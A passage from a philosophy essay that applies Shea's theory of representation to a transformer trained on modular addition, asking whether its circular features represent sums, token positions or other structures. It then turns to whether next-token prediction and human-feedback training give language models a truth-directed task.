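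This suggests that a single circle has a less precise content, which covers 95 and its neighbours on the circle. That content can be stated as *14 times the sum is about 87, mod 113*. This avoids a list such as *the sum is 87, 95 or 103*, which looks like the arbitrary sort that Shea excludes. The circle for frequency 35 would have the content *35 times the sum is about 48, mod 113*, and so on for the other three. Each circle would then make its own contribution to the answer, which fits the finding by Nanda and colleagues that removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably.

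All five circles may also represent the exact sum, each with some noise. Shea's soft constraint does not rule this out, because it applies to states that exclude one another, and the circles are all active together. He notes that the visual system has several representations of where an object is. But this reading would not explain why the network needs *different* frequencies. Five copies of the circle for frequency 14 would all have the same near miss at 103. On either reading, the ten directions together represent the sum.

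### Does the circle work like a map?

Under Shea's theory, the arrangement of numbers on circles is a structural representation only if the network uses a relation between the points that matches a relation relevant to its task. The same condition applies to the links between a rat's place cells.

That relation is not nearness. The network does not treat nearby points as nearby numbers, and for frequency 14 they are not. Any other nonzero frequency would have worked as well, because the scoring step picks out the right sum at all of them, as Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) note in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*. They also trained a network with 2,944 neurons to add four numbers mod 47. Its neurons were spread almost evenly over all 23 frequencies, only one of which puts consecutive numbers side by side.

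A circle with frequency 1 would match numerical order, but only as a by-product of matching addition. Concluding from the circle that the network represents which numbers are close together would be the kind of inference that *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* warns against. A system's states may match one structure only because they match another that explains the system's behaviour more directly.

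The network relies on the composition of rotations. Turning by the angle for 40 and then by the angle for 55 gives the same result as turning by the angle for 95, at any frequency. This correspondence between rotations and sums does not make the combined-angle features a structural representation in Shea's sense, which requires parts that occur in the same episode and a relation between them that has content. The network produces one combined state for each pair of inputs and never compares the state for 95 with the state for 96. The features resemble honeybee dances in this respect. One rule relates all the states to what they represent, including states that never occurred in training, so the features' correspondence with sums is a systematic kind of UE information.

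The embeddings are better candidates for structural representation. The embeddings of 40 and 55 do occur together, and the network responds to a relation between them, the total of their angles. Shea discusses a similar case in vision, where the brain can use the difference between the directions of the two eyes to judge how far away an object is. He denies that this difference is a structural representation, because it represents the object's distance and not a relation between the eyes. In the network, by contrast, the total of the angles matches a relation between the numbers the embeddings represent, namely that they sum to 95.

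Suppose training had put the embedding of 55 where that of 63 belongs on every circle. The network would still respond differently to 55 than to most other tokens, but adding 55 to any other number would give a result 8 too high, just as a misplaced town on a map makes every route through it wrong.

However, Shea denies that a step in a computation is itself a structural representation. A visual system may compute the motion of a whole surface from local colours and motions, and its success may depend on how these local features relate to surface motion in the world, without any of its states representing that relation. So the network does not represent the general rule of addition merely by following it. But the two embeddings together could still represent that these particular numbers sum to 95, and they seem to satisfy the wording of his definition of a UE structural correspondence.

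That definition also excludes a relation that affects the network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that the length of the summed vector that enters the neurons varies with the *difference* between the inputs. For 100 and 108 at frequency 14, the length is very nearly 2, the maximum. For 102 and 106, which also sum to 95, the points are almost opposite each other and the length is about 0.03. This difference has no significance for addition. It only weakens the signal at one frequency, and the other frequencies have to compensate.

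### The output scores

By the last stage, the network has a separate score for each of the 113 tokens. Shea argues that ALCOVE's output nodes have both kinds of content, *the object is in category A* and *put the object in box A*. By the same reasoning, a high score for token 95 means both *the sum is 95* and *give 95 as the answer*. Shea also allows the strength of a state to represent how likely something is, which fits these scores because the network converts them into probabilities.

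The token's index is a more plausible content here than it was in the middle of the network. To answer 95, the network has to output the token at a certain index, and Shea accepts directive contents about the means by which a system performs its task, such as the velocity of his imaginary vehicle. The score can therefore have *output the token at index 95* as one of its contents, since outputting that token is a means of giving the sum.

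The contents of the different stages also have to fit together. Shea's example is a system in the prefrontal cortex that judges moving dots by colour in some trials and by direction in others. One state could represent either that most of the dots are red or that the display is red overall. Another could represent either that the colour of most dots will determine the reward or that the overall colour will. These contents explain the system's choices if both concern most of the dots or both concern the overall colour, but not if one concerns most of the dots and the other the overall colour.

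| Stage | Contents about numbers | Contents about positions |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | The numbers are 40 and 55 | The tokens are at positions 40 and 55 |
| Combined angles | The sum is 95 | The answer is at position 95 |
| Scores | Give 95 as the answer | Output the token at position 95 |

A reading can switch columns where the network converts tokens into numbers or numbers back into tokens, but switching for the combined angles alone would make little sense. Each column is coherent by itself, so requiring the readings to fit together does not favour numbers over positions.

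The causal structure of the computation does not favour them either. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that, at least in some cases, a state's role as a variable in an abstract causal model captures its content well. In trained networks, researchers may have to rotate the space of activations to find the state that plays a given role. The combined angles fit this description, since their vehicles are directions across many neurons. Yet a model with two inputs, an intermediate result and an answer has the same form whether its variables stand for numbers or for positions. The reason to favour the first column is the assumption that the task is to output sums.

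### Neander's alternative

Karen Neander defended a different way of choosing contents. As Shea presents her view, a state represents conditions that the organism is causally sensitive to and can distinguish from others. A frog cannot tell a fly from a moving pellet, so R represents something like *little black moving thing*, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has not misrepresented anything. She argues partly that nothing inside the detector has malfunctioned. Another of her arguments draws on research into how toads keep track of prey in order to catch it.

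Shea answers that how a toad detects prey is a separate question from what its states represent. If a toad moves to a place full of little black things that are not food, it will do badly. If its state represents only *there is a little black thing here*, the state will be true each time the toad snaps, so its content cannot explain the failure. Shea also holds that misrepresentation does not require a malfunction, because surroundings can differ from those in which the behaviour developed.

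The adding network is directly sensitive only to which entries of its input rows are active, so on a view like Neander's, the combined-angle features would represent a class of input patterns. Suppose someone types 41 and 55, but a fault in the software that prepares the input activates entry 40 instead of 41. The network outputs 95, when the right answer is 96. If the task is to add the numbers people enter, then on Shea's view the network falsely represents the sum as 95, and this error explains the wrong answer even though the weights haven't changed since training. On a view like Neander's, the network represented its input correctly, and the mistake happened before the input arrived.

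Shea's reply is weaker here than for the toad. A toad that eats pellets will starve, whatever anyone thinks its states represent. Nothing comparable happens to the network when it adds the wrong numbers, and its answer of 95 is a failure only if we assume its task is to add the numbers people typed rather than the entries it received.

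## Does the training task single out numbers, or only a pattern among tokens?

The people who trained the adding network meant the tokens to stand for numbers, but the network received only rows with one active entry, and the training targets were positions in the vocabulary. If training would have gone the same way whatever the tokens stood for, it gives no reason to prefer *the sum is 95* to another description that fits the same table of answers. This is the relabelling argument. Its first step, that training would have gone the same way, is a theorem for simple networks.

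### Why the names make no difference

Suppose someone swaps tokens 5 and 90 everywhere in the training data, and also swaps their starting weights. Multiplying a one-hot row by the embedding matrix picks out the weights for the active entry, so the network now gets for 90 the vector it used to get for 5. Every later calculation uses the same numbers as before, so gradient descent makes the same changes to the weights and stores them under the swapped tokens. The same holds at every later step, so after 40,000 steps the original and swapped networks differ only in that 5 and 90 have changed places.

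If each starting weight comes independently from the same distribution, the swapped start is exactly as likely as the original. A single new random start would almost never match the swapped weights, but over many random starts, training on the swapped data produces the same mix of trained networks, apart from the swap.

Mathematicians call a learning method with this property permutation-equivariant. *Why Do You Grok?* proves that gradient descent has it when networks with one hidden layer of squaring neurons learn modular addition. The paper extends the proof to weight decay and to Adam, a common learning rule that keeps running averages of the slopes. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022) states the corresponding result for fully connected networks in general. Nanda and colleagues' transformer is not fully connected, but the identities of its number tokens enter only through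 the embedding and the output weights, so the same reasoning applies if the permutation leaves the equals sign unchanged.

The result is exact only if the tokens start out alike. It would fail if the embedding row for 5 initially overlapped more with the row for 6 than with the row for 90, or if the embedding came from a model already trained on ordinary text. Choosing the training pairs at random doesn't affect the result, because a random draw is as likely to pick the renamed pairs as the original ones.

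In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) found a similar freedom in the finished weights. Gromov gave a formula for weights that add a and b mod p, and pointed out that replacing a with any function of a, and b with any function of b, gives weights that add the results instead, with the output weights unchanged. For example, no two numbers from 0 to 112 have the same cube mod 113, so a table of sums of cubes mod 113 is an addition table with the inputs renamed. Its entry for 2 and 3 is 8 + 27 = 35. A network trained on that table would not have to cube anything, because its embedding would put token 2 where an ordinary adding network puts token 8.

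The pattern in the table still matters a great deal. Gromov notes that networks cannot generalize on the vast majority of possible tables, because most of them amount to random answers.

### How many namings keep the sums true?

After the swap of 5 and 90, the table says that 2 + 3 = 90. So not every renaming leaves a table that people would recognize as addition, and it is worth asking how many do. The two inputs of the transformer share an embedding, so they have to share their names, but the outputs have their own weights and can have different names. Let the input x become ux + s and the output y become uy + 2s, where u is not zero. If a + b = c mod 113, then

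(ua + s) + (ub + s) = u(a + b) + 2s = uc + 2s

and the renamed equation is also true. Take 40 + 55 = 95 with u = 2 and s = 1. The inputs become 81 and 111, which sum to 192, or 79 mod 113. The output becomes 2 × 95 + 2 = 192, which is again 79.

No other namings work. Let f give the new names of the inputs and g those of the outputs, so that f(a) + f(b) = g(a + b). Setting b to 0 gives g(a) = f(a) + f(0), and therefore

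f(a) + f(b) = f(a + b) + f(0)

Setting b to 1 shows that increasing the old name by 1 always adds the same amount, f(1) − f(0), to the new name. If we write u for that amount and s for f(0), we get the rule above. There are 112 choices for u and 113 for s, which gives 12,656 namings, including the usual one. The number of namings depends on which tokens have to share their names.

| Names | Number of namings | Is zero fixed? |
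|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs all share one set of names | 112 | Yes |
| Inputs share names, outputs have their own | 12,656 | No |
| First inputs, second inputs and outputs each have their own | 1,430,128 | No |

Training does not even fix which token represents zero. Zero is the number that leaves other numbers unchanged when we add it to them. But a token leaves 40 unchanged only if the input and output tokens for 40 count as the same thing, and nothing in this network's training connects the two.

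The circles do not show which names are correct either. Renaming the tokens with u = 14 turns the circle for frequency 14 into a circle for frequency 1, with the tokens in numerical order. The network's other frequencies, 35, 41, 42 and 52, become 54, 11, 3 and 36. McCracken and colleagues use this kind of remapping to compare neurons of different frequencies, which look alike once each is remapped to frequency 1. A network's frequencies also depend on its random starting weights, as He and colleagues found, so they cannot be used to tell which names are correct.

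Some facts hold under all 12,656 namings. The pairs (40, 55) and (41, 54) always have the same answer. Token 41 is always halfway between 40 and 42, because 40 + 42 and 41 + 41 have the same answer. But even whether 41 comes right after 40 depends on the naming, since with u = 2 it comes two places after.

### Adding or multiplying?

Under every naming so far, the operation has been addition mod 113. We can also reinterpret the operation, as a smaller table shows. The numbers from 1 to 6 are all powers of 3 mod 7. The exponents 0 to 5 give 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, in that order. In the following table, the numbers outside the brackets are products mod 7 and the numbers inside are sums mod 6.

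| | 1 (0) | 3 (1) | 2 (2) | 6 (3) | 4 (4) | 5 (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 (0)** | 1 (0) | 3 (1) | 2 (2) | 6 (3) | 4 (4) | 5 (5) |
| **3 (1)** | 3 (1) | 2 (2) | 6 (3) | 4 (4) | 5 (5) | 1 (0) |
| **2 (2)** | 2 (2) | 6 (3) | 4 (4) | 5 (5) | 1 (0) | 3 (1) |
| **6 (3)** | 6 (3) | 4 (4) | 5 (5) | 1 (0) | 3 (1) | 2 (2) |
| **4 (4)** | 4 (4) | 5 (5) | 1 (0) | 3 (1) | 2 (2) | 6 (3) |
| **5 (5)** | 5 (5) | 1 (0) | 3 (1) | 2 (2) | 6 (3) | 4 (4) |

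In the row for 4 and the column for 5, the product is 6, because 4 × 5 = 20 and 20 is 6 more than a multiple of 7. The bracketed numbers, also 4 and 5, add to 9, which is 3 mod 6, and 3 is the partner of 6. All 36 cells agree in the same way. Suppose one laboratory trains a network to multiply these six numbers and another trains one to add mod 6. If they list the tokens in matching order and start from the same weights and pairs, their computers will do the same calculations and produce identical networks, so the training does not determine whether those networks add or multiply.

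Multiplying the numbers from 1 to 112 mod 113 is the same training problem as adding mod 112, which is why Nguyen could find addition on circles inside a network trained to multiply. Nguyen found the circles for ten primes, and for the prime 113 they appeared in about 80% of random starts. Addition mod 112 should therefore produce them equally often.

The main network in this debate, which adds mod 113, can also be read as multiplying mod 227. There are 113 nonzero squares mod 227, and each is a power of 4. Let token n stand for 4 to the power of n, mod 227. Then 2, 3 and 5 stand for 16, 64 and 116, so 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 16 × 64 = 116, which is true mod 227. The same works for every other pair.

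A third reading of the task doesn't involve numbers. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) describe the same task as composing elements of a cyclic group, such as the rotations that leave a regular 113-sided polygon looking the same. They also trained networks to compose the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. They propose that networks use one method for all such tasks, in which the embedding is a memorized lookup table that turns each token into a matrix, and the network multiplies the matrices. Adding angles on a circle is then a special case because of the pattern in the table, whether or not anyone thinks of the tokens as numbers.

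The table does rule out some operations. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) points out that zero needs separate treatment when turning multiplication into addition. Zero times anything is zero, so zero's row in the multiplication table repeats a single answer, which no row of an addition table does. So a network trained on multiplication with zero included could not be read as simply adding.

### Is the pattern enough?

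A defender of the sum could reply that numbers are nothing more than places in a pattern. Paul Benacerraf gave the classic argument for this kind of view in *What Numbers Could Not Be* (1965). He imagined two children who are taught different accounts of numbers as sets. One learns that each number is the set of all smaller numbers, so 3 is a member of 17. The other learns that each number after zero is the set containing only the number before it, so 3 is not a member of 17. The children agree about all of arithmetic, and no fact about numbers could show which of them is right. Benacerraf concluded that numbers are not sets or any other kind of object, and that arithmetic describes a structure that many different collections could have. The views that grew out of this argument are known as mathematical structuralism.

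If structuralism is right, representing a sum mod 113 requires only representing a place in the right structure. It would then be a mistake to ask whether the feature represents the number or the place, just as it is a mistake to ask which of the two children has the real 3.

But the structure of the adding table does not give each place a unique role, as the structure of the counting numbers does. Among the counting numbers, zero is the only one with nothing before it, one comes next, and so on, so two collections with that structure match up in only one way. Addition mod 113 has no such starting point, and even when we fix zero, any of the other 112 tokens could serve as 1. Structuralists face a similar problem with the complex numbers i and −i, which have the same role in algebra although they are different numbers. So structuralism can explain why *the sum is 95* and *the sum is 79* are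 equally good descriptions of one state, but it cannot make either of them the right one.

Adding multiplication to the training task would rule out the other namings. Suppose people trained the network on both tables, with the same tokens for both, and a renaming had to keep products as well as sums true. Then (ua + s)(ub + s) must equal u(ab) + 2s for all a and b. With a and b both 0, this gives s² = 2s, so s is 0 or 2. With a = 0 and b = 1, s = 2 would make u zero, which is not allowed, so s is 0. With a and b both 1, u² = u, so u is 1, which leaves only the usual names. The freedom to rename tokens therefore comes from training on addition alone, and a network that did more arithmetic would tie each token to one particular number.

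The view that the content is just a structure has a more general problem. In 1927, Bertrand Russell argued that people know only the structure of the physical world beyond their perceptions. The mathematician Max Newman objected the following year that this is hardly any knowledge. Given enough objects, some relation among them has any structure we like, because we can label the objects and copy the relation from the labels. Any 113 people, for example, have an operation that follows the adding table. We number them and say that persons 40 and 55 yield person 95, and so on for every other pair. If the adding network's features represent only that the tokens have some operation with this structure, they represent little more than that there are 113 tokens.

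The natural reply to Newman is to specify the operation we mean, which for the network is the one that maps two input tokens to the answer people supplied in training. That operation shaped the network's weights, while most of the 113-token operations that Newman's method yields had no effect on it. Shea similarly counts only the structural correspondences that a system uses for its task, to exclude those that are too easy to find.

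*Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (Sivasankar, 2026) provides some evidence that the pattern is in the network and not just in the labels. Sivasankar trained 60 transformers to multiply modulo 59, 97 or 113, averaged each hidden neuron's activity over all inputs with the same answer, and listed the averages by exponent, in the usual numerical order and in random orders. He then measured how many neurons followed the same wave in each order. In all 60 networks, this measure reached a fixed threshold first in the exponent order. The threshold favoured that order, which scored higher even before training, but after a correction for this it still came first in at least 16 of the 20 networks at each prime. A pattern in the neurons' activity does not prove that later processing uses it, but an arbitrary labelling would not have done so well. The numerical order had no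 comparable advantage, although the experimenter had used those numbers to name the tokens.

This answer to Newman makes the structure substantial by tying it to tokens and the answers people supplied for them. That is a problem for anyone who wants the features to represent numbers, because the resulting content is something like *the answer is the token at this place in the pattern of supplied answers*, which is about tokens.

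Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, studied networks that could learn only the pattern among tokens, because the tokens got new meanings at random in every training sequence. Each sequence contained about 200 equations from small groups, such as addition mod 6 or the turns and flips of a square, written with 16 tokens. The main model was still almost perfect, even on equations it could not copy from earlier in the sequence and on groups that were not in its training data.

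The model did not use circles. One of its methods was to recognize the identity element, which leaves other elements unchanged, as zero does in addition. Its internal activity separated equations with an identity element from those without one, whichever token had that role. When Todd and colleagues pushed the activity for other equations towards the identity group, the model became more likely to repeat one of the two inputs as its answer. A state like this plausibly represents a role in a pattern and nothing about particular tokens. The adding network's states differ because each of its tokens keeps the same role throughout training, so the embedding can store that role permanently.

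### Is the leftover indeterminacy harmless?

Shea would probably not mind if several ways of naming the content were equally good. He calls the indeterminacy that remains in simple systems "unobjectionable". He suggests that a state might have all of the rival contents, so that we can use any of them in an explanation, or that it might have a single content that our words are too precise to express.

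The second suggestion suits the 12,656 namings well. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit also means multiplying by one number and adding another, and 20°C and 68°F are two names for the same temperature. In the same way, *the sum is 95* and *the sum is 79* could be two names for one place in the pattern. But we know what the temperature scales measure, whereas the network's names share only a place among tokens. The comparison therefore makes the indeterminacy less worrying, but it doesn't show that the network represents numbers.

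Shea also requires that the contents of different components fit together, which rules out some ways of naming the tokens. Suppose we rename the inputs with u = 2 and s = 1 but leave the outputs with their usual names. One of the network's answers then reads as 81 + 111 = 95, which is false, and its answers would be right only for pairs whose answer is token 111. Mixed namings like this make a successful network appear to fail on nearly every pair. The same answers count as right under all 12,656 consistent namings, and also under the readings in terms of products and rotations.

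The indeterminacy therefore doesn't prevent us from using content to explain the network's successes and failures. If a fault puts the features in the state for 103 instead of 95, then on every consistent reading the state is mistaken and the mistake can explain the wrong output. But the competing readings differ more than those in Shea's frog example. *Flying insect* and *flying nutritious object* apply to mostly the same things, whereas a sum, a product and a rotation are different kinds of thing. Someone who accepts this much indeterminacy can still use content to explain the network, but can no longer claim that it represents sums and not products.

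### What would select numbers?

Nanda and colleagues meant token 40 to stand for 40 and the table to show addition. If the experimenters' intentions determined what a network represents, they would settle the question, but the network's content would then come from its designers. The two identical networks from the two laboratories would have different contents, one about products mod 7 and the other about sums mod 6, although no measurement of either network could reveal the difference.

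Other uses of the same tokens could help narrow down which number each token stands for, without appeal to anyone's intentions. Suppose the network also had to identify which of two input tokens was larger. Only two of the 12,656 namings would fit the table of comparisons, the usual one and one that reverses the order by turning x into 112 − x, with "larger" and "smaller" exchanged. But an order is still a pattern among tokens, and the letters of an alphabet have an order too.

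Counting would do more to single out numbers, because it connects the tokens to something besides other tokens. A network could receive pictures of dots, select the token for how many there are, and then use that same token in its additions. The token for 5 would then correspond to five dots, and the network would succeed because two dots and three more make five. Shea makes a similar point about the system that animals and people use to compare quantities. That system works for many kinds of objects, so the best explanation of its success includes how many there are. In a simpler animal that only ever followed the larger of two shoals, a similar mechanism might represent the number of fish and not number in general. By that standard, an adding network whose tokens are never connected to anything countable has even less claim to represent numbers.

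### The sum or the index?

The relabelling argument confirms that the combined-angle features don't represent a token's index, meaning its position in the vocabulary. Changing the index changes only where training stores the token's weights, whereas the token's place in the pattern helps explain how the network finds the answer.

*The sum is 95* correctly describes that place, and it is the most convenient description for people who think of the tokens as numbers. But it explains the network's success no better than *the sum is 79*, with the inputs renamed to match, or a product of squares mod 227. Leaving aside what the experimenters meant, the combined-angle features of a network trained only on this table are best read as representing where the answer belongs among the tokens. The training gives no reason to think that the tokens are numbers.

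## What task does a language model acquire from next-token training and later rewards?

The adding network was trained on a single table, whereas a language model is trained on text in which the same number tokens appear in sums, products, prices, dates and recipes. Renaming the tokens in a way that kept addition true would usually turn some of the other text into nonsense, which rules out most of the renamings that were possible for the adding network. But text contains mistakes, and a language model learns to predict what people wrote, whether or not it was right. A feature that seems to track a sum might only track what people tend to write after an equals sign.

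### The best predictor is not the best adder

A language model takes in a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its training objective is the cross-entropy loss again, with the token that actually came next as the target. For a text of T tokens,

L = −(1/T) × [sum over all positions t of log p(token t, given the tokens before it)]

Suppose that "36+59=" appears in 100 training texts, followed by 95 in 97 of them and by 85 in the other three. (Anyone who forgets to carry the 1 from 6 + 9 gets 85.) Suppose also that 95 and 85 are single tokens, and that nothing earlier in the texts hints at which will follow. If the model gives 85 the probability q and 95 the rest, its average loss at this point is

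−0.97 × log(1 − q) − 0.03 × log q

| Probability of 85 | Probability of 95 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.171 |
| 0.03 | 0.97 | **0.135** |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.148 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.208 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite |

The best predictor gives 85 a probability of 0.03, and a model that was certain of the right answer would have an infinite loss. Training settles at 0.03 because the slopes for the score of 85 cancel there. As before, the slope for a token's score is its probability minus its target, so the 97 correct texts together push the score down by 97 × 0.03 = 2.91, and the three mistaken texts push it up by 3 × 0.97 = 2.91.

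*Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) states the general result that, up to a constant, the expected loss measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true distribution of the next token in each context. In the example, the constant is 0.135. A model that gives the wrong answer, 85, a probability of 0.001 has an additional loss of 0.073 because 85 appears more often than the model predicts.

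If the model samples its output from the probabilities that best fit the texts, it will answer 85 about three times in 100. Those answers are wrong as addition, but a model that never gave them would fit the texts less well. If the model always outputs its most probable token, it answers 95 every time, and its answers differ from the correct sums only where most writers make the same mistake.

Addition and next-token prediction also have different answers when the context identifies a careless writer. Suppose the three writers who put 85 always forget to carry and the other 97 never do. If "27+48=65" appears earlier on the page, the writer must be one of the three, and the best predictor gives 85 a probability of 1. A model that predicts better on that page therefore gives the correct sum a lower probability.

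### Warsaw or Kraków?

The philosopher Iwan Williams describes a similar case, where what is true differs from what people write, in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, nobody retrains the model, and for a while few people hear the news. The model still completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". It now fails if its task is to name capitals, but it still succeeds if its task is to give the most likely next word, because most people would still write "Warsaw".

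Williams determines which task the model has by looking at what stabilized its dispositions. In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict ordinary text, and only the difference between the predicted and the actual next token changes its weights. These updates don't depend on whether a continuation is true, so nothing selects against the most likely one when it is false. Pre-training therefore stabilizes a disposition to produce probable continuations, many of which are also true.

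The Kraków case has no equivalent in arithmetic because, unlike a country's capital, the sum of 36 and 59 could not have been different. An experiment can vary only the text. Krestnikov (2026) did this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, training transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, including multi-step arithmetic and solving equations. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one condition, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In another, all the wrong solutions to problems of the same type followed a single false rule.

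A model that only matched the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution a probability of 0.5. Earlier studies usually compared the correct solution with one wrong solution, which makes models look better than they are. If the errors can take ten forms, a model that gives the correct solution 0.5 and each wrong one 0.05 rates the correct solution higher in every such comparison, even though the wrong solutions together are just as probable. Krestnikov therefore summed the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced.

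A model with 86 million weights gave the correct solutions 59.0% of the probability when the alternatives were random errors. Three smaller models gave them less than half, partly because some of the probability went to strings that never occurred in training. When the alternatives followed the consistent false rules, the correct solutions got between 43.5% and 48.8% at all four sizes, and came closer to half when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. The largest model could do the arithmetic, since the correct solutions got 99.7% when Krestnikov trained it on a related set of problems with no false rule.

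These results mostly support Williams. When falsehoods in the training text were as regular as truths, the models learned little or no preference for truth. The one exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in each solution and left the other steps correct. Against that rule, correct solutions scored 55.6% in the largest model, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this result.

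The cause of the model's preference for correct solutions over random errors is unknown. Krestnikov expected it to be economy, as with the adding network's preference for sums over a memorized list, and tested this with false rules that required the model to store 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. If economy were responsible, the model should have given more probability to the truth when the false rule was more complicated, but it did not.

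Krestnikov also trained larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, on text in which the wrong answers followed a learnable pattern. This lowered the share of correct answers from 55% to 43%. The models had learned the pattern and used it, as good predictors of that text should.

### Does the sum explain success directly?

A model whose task is to predict text might still represent things other than text in the process. Williams divides Shea's requirement that a system exploit a structural correspondence into two conditions, causal sensitivity and success relevance. The colours of neurons may match something outside the brain, but they fail the first condition because no process in the brain responds to them. Distances between states in a frog's brain would fail the second if they matched only the distances between asteroids in a far galaxy, because that match would not help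 the frog catch flies.

Williams cites an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on questions about capitals as evidence that language models can meet the first condition. At certain layers, the models they studied turned a state that favoured "Poland" into one that favoured "Warsaw" by adding a particular vector. Adding the same vector to a state that favoured "China" shifted the output towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so the mechanism is more complicated than this, but the models still seem to use relations between their states.

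Success relevance is harder to establish, since a state may match a pattern in the world only because it matches a pattern in text.

Shea's distinction between mediated and unmediated explanations turns this worry into an argument that the model's features don't represent sums. A feature that is in a certain state whenever the sum is 95 helps the model predict the next token only because people who write "36+59=" usually go on to write the correct sum. If they usually wrote something else, the feature would be less useful for prediction, even though the sum would still be 95. So the feature's correlation with the sum gives only a mediated explanation of the model's success, like the correlation between the quantity r and brightness in Shea's imaginary vehicle, which mattered only because brightness varied with position. The unmediated explanation is that the feature correlates with the usual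 continuation, so on Shea's theory its content should be *95 usually comes next*. The same argument applies to the adding network unless we assume that its task was to add.

One reply is that the usual continuations form a pattern only if we describe them as sums. There are 8,100 strings like "36+59=" with two-digit numbers, and listing what usually follows each one gives 8,100 unconnected facts. "People usually write the sum" covers all of them, as well as strings that nobody has written. There are more than eight quadrillion pairs of eight-digit numbers, and nearly all of them are missing from every training corpus, so they have no usual continuation that a feature could correlate with. If a model still adds them correctly, we have to mention addition to explain how. A sceptic who appeals instead to what people *would* write after such a string still relies on addition, because what they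 would write depends on the sum.

This reply establishes that sums help explain the model's success. But they may do so only indirectly, by explaining what people write, which in turn explains the model's success.

A better reply is that an intermediate step in a computation can have its own content, as ALCOVE's hidden nodes do. Williams likewise suggests that a language model continuing a text by someone who is bad at geography might start from the actual capitals and then shift its answer away from the truth. Similarly, a model that has recognized that a writer forgets to carry might first work out 95 and then subtract ten.

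In such a model, a later stage uses the relation between sums and what people write to turn the sum into a prediction, so the relation is more than a convenient fact about the surroundings. Nothing in Shea's vehicle uses the relation between brightness and position in that way. Subtracting ten would make no sense if the earlier state already represented what this writer would put. The assignment that fits the algorithm is *the sum is 95* for the earlier state and *this writer will put 85* for the later one.

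A good predictor doesn't have to work like this. When the writer seems careless, a model could add the digits without carrying and never compute 95. Or it could map familiar strings directly to their usual continuations, which Williams considers equally possible for countries and capitals. The next-token objective is compatible with all of these methods, so we can find out which one a particular model uses only by examining it.

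Williams proposes a test for cases where word statistics don't match the facts. For example, "Australia" may well appear more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", its capital. An experimenter could adjust a model's internal states to match either the real capitals or the word statistics more closely, and see which change improves the model's performance more. If the model has only had pre-training, performance should be measured by how probable its outputs are in human text, even though the test is meant to show whether the model uses facts about the world.

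The closest experiment that Williams found is by Chen and colleagues, who pushed models' internal states away from those that matched a city's actual coordinates. The models then got worse at naming the city's country. But they scored the answers against the truth, although the models had only learned to predict text, and they did not repeat the test with a rival structure taken from word statistics. A version for arithmetic would need sums that are usually followed by a wrong answer in text, because for all other sums the usual continuation is the correct answer.

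Mallory argues in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* that an embedding describes the contexts in which its word appears. One of Wang's theorems fits this view. If a model predicts accurately and two tokens are common enough, the distance between their embeddings reflects how different their contexts are. But both claims are about states that stand for single tokens. A state that combines 36 with 59 has no word whose contexts it could describe, so it may have a different kind of content from the embeddings that feed into it.

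### Can human ratings make truth the standard?

Developers usually train a language model further after pre-training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people say which of two responses they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences, and training then shifts the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Williams argues that this can change the model's task. If raters reject an answer because it is false, its falsity helps cause the change in the weights, which never happens in pre-training.

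Coelho Mollo and Millière defend the same conclusion in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from any ultimate functions it serves by doing so. In their example, judges choose the more factually accurate of two responses, and training makes responses of that kind more probable. The internal states that survive training do so because they carry information about the world that helps the model to be accurate.

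Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, thinks it would be odd if a procedure as marginal as training with later rewards made a model's states be about the world, since language models are already impressive after pre-training. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a procedure can change the standard that applies to a model without adding much to its abilities. The example of 36 + 59 supports their reply. Lowering the probability of 85 from 0.03 to nearly zero hardly changes what the model does, but 85 now counts as a mistake, whereas before it fit the training statistics.

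The harder objection is that raters may be applying a standard other than truth. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the features of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics (which words tend to appear together) and that fine-tuning redirects these features towards human beliefs. It also argues that competence about the world, at least where understanding is concerned, does not require states directed at the world.

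The two views differ when raters are wrong. Raters who have not heard about the move to Kraków will prefer "Warsaw", and a rater who forgets to carry will prefer 85. In both cases, training reinforces the answer the rater prefers. If a child's clapping can have the function of making a parent smile, as Shea holds, then the model's answers seem to have the function of winning the raters' approval.

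In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, Cojocariu (2026) concludes more broadly that a language model's selection history "borrows its world-connection from human raters". Theories that base content on selection became credible through their application to animals, whose success at feeding and fleeing depends instead on the world itself. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly argues that a language model can access truths about the world only through people, who can easily distort them.

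In a 2026 blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people also depend on others to be able to think about many things, such as quarks and ancient cities. This answers the worry about information, since a long chain of testimony can still carry information about its source. The worry about selection remains, because the raters' beliefs change the weights, and the facts affect the weights only by influencing those beliefs.

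Raters can check a simple sum such as 36 + 59 for themselves, so the answer they believe is nearly always correct, and they believe it because it is correct. When raters are wrong, though, training favors the answer they believe, just as it fitted the adding network to its table and not to the rule behind it. Human feedback therefore gives a model the task of satisfying its raters, which it usually does by adding correctly.

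### Can pre-training do it alone?

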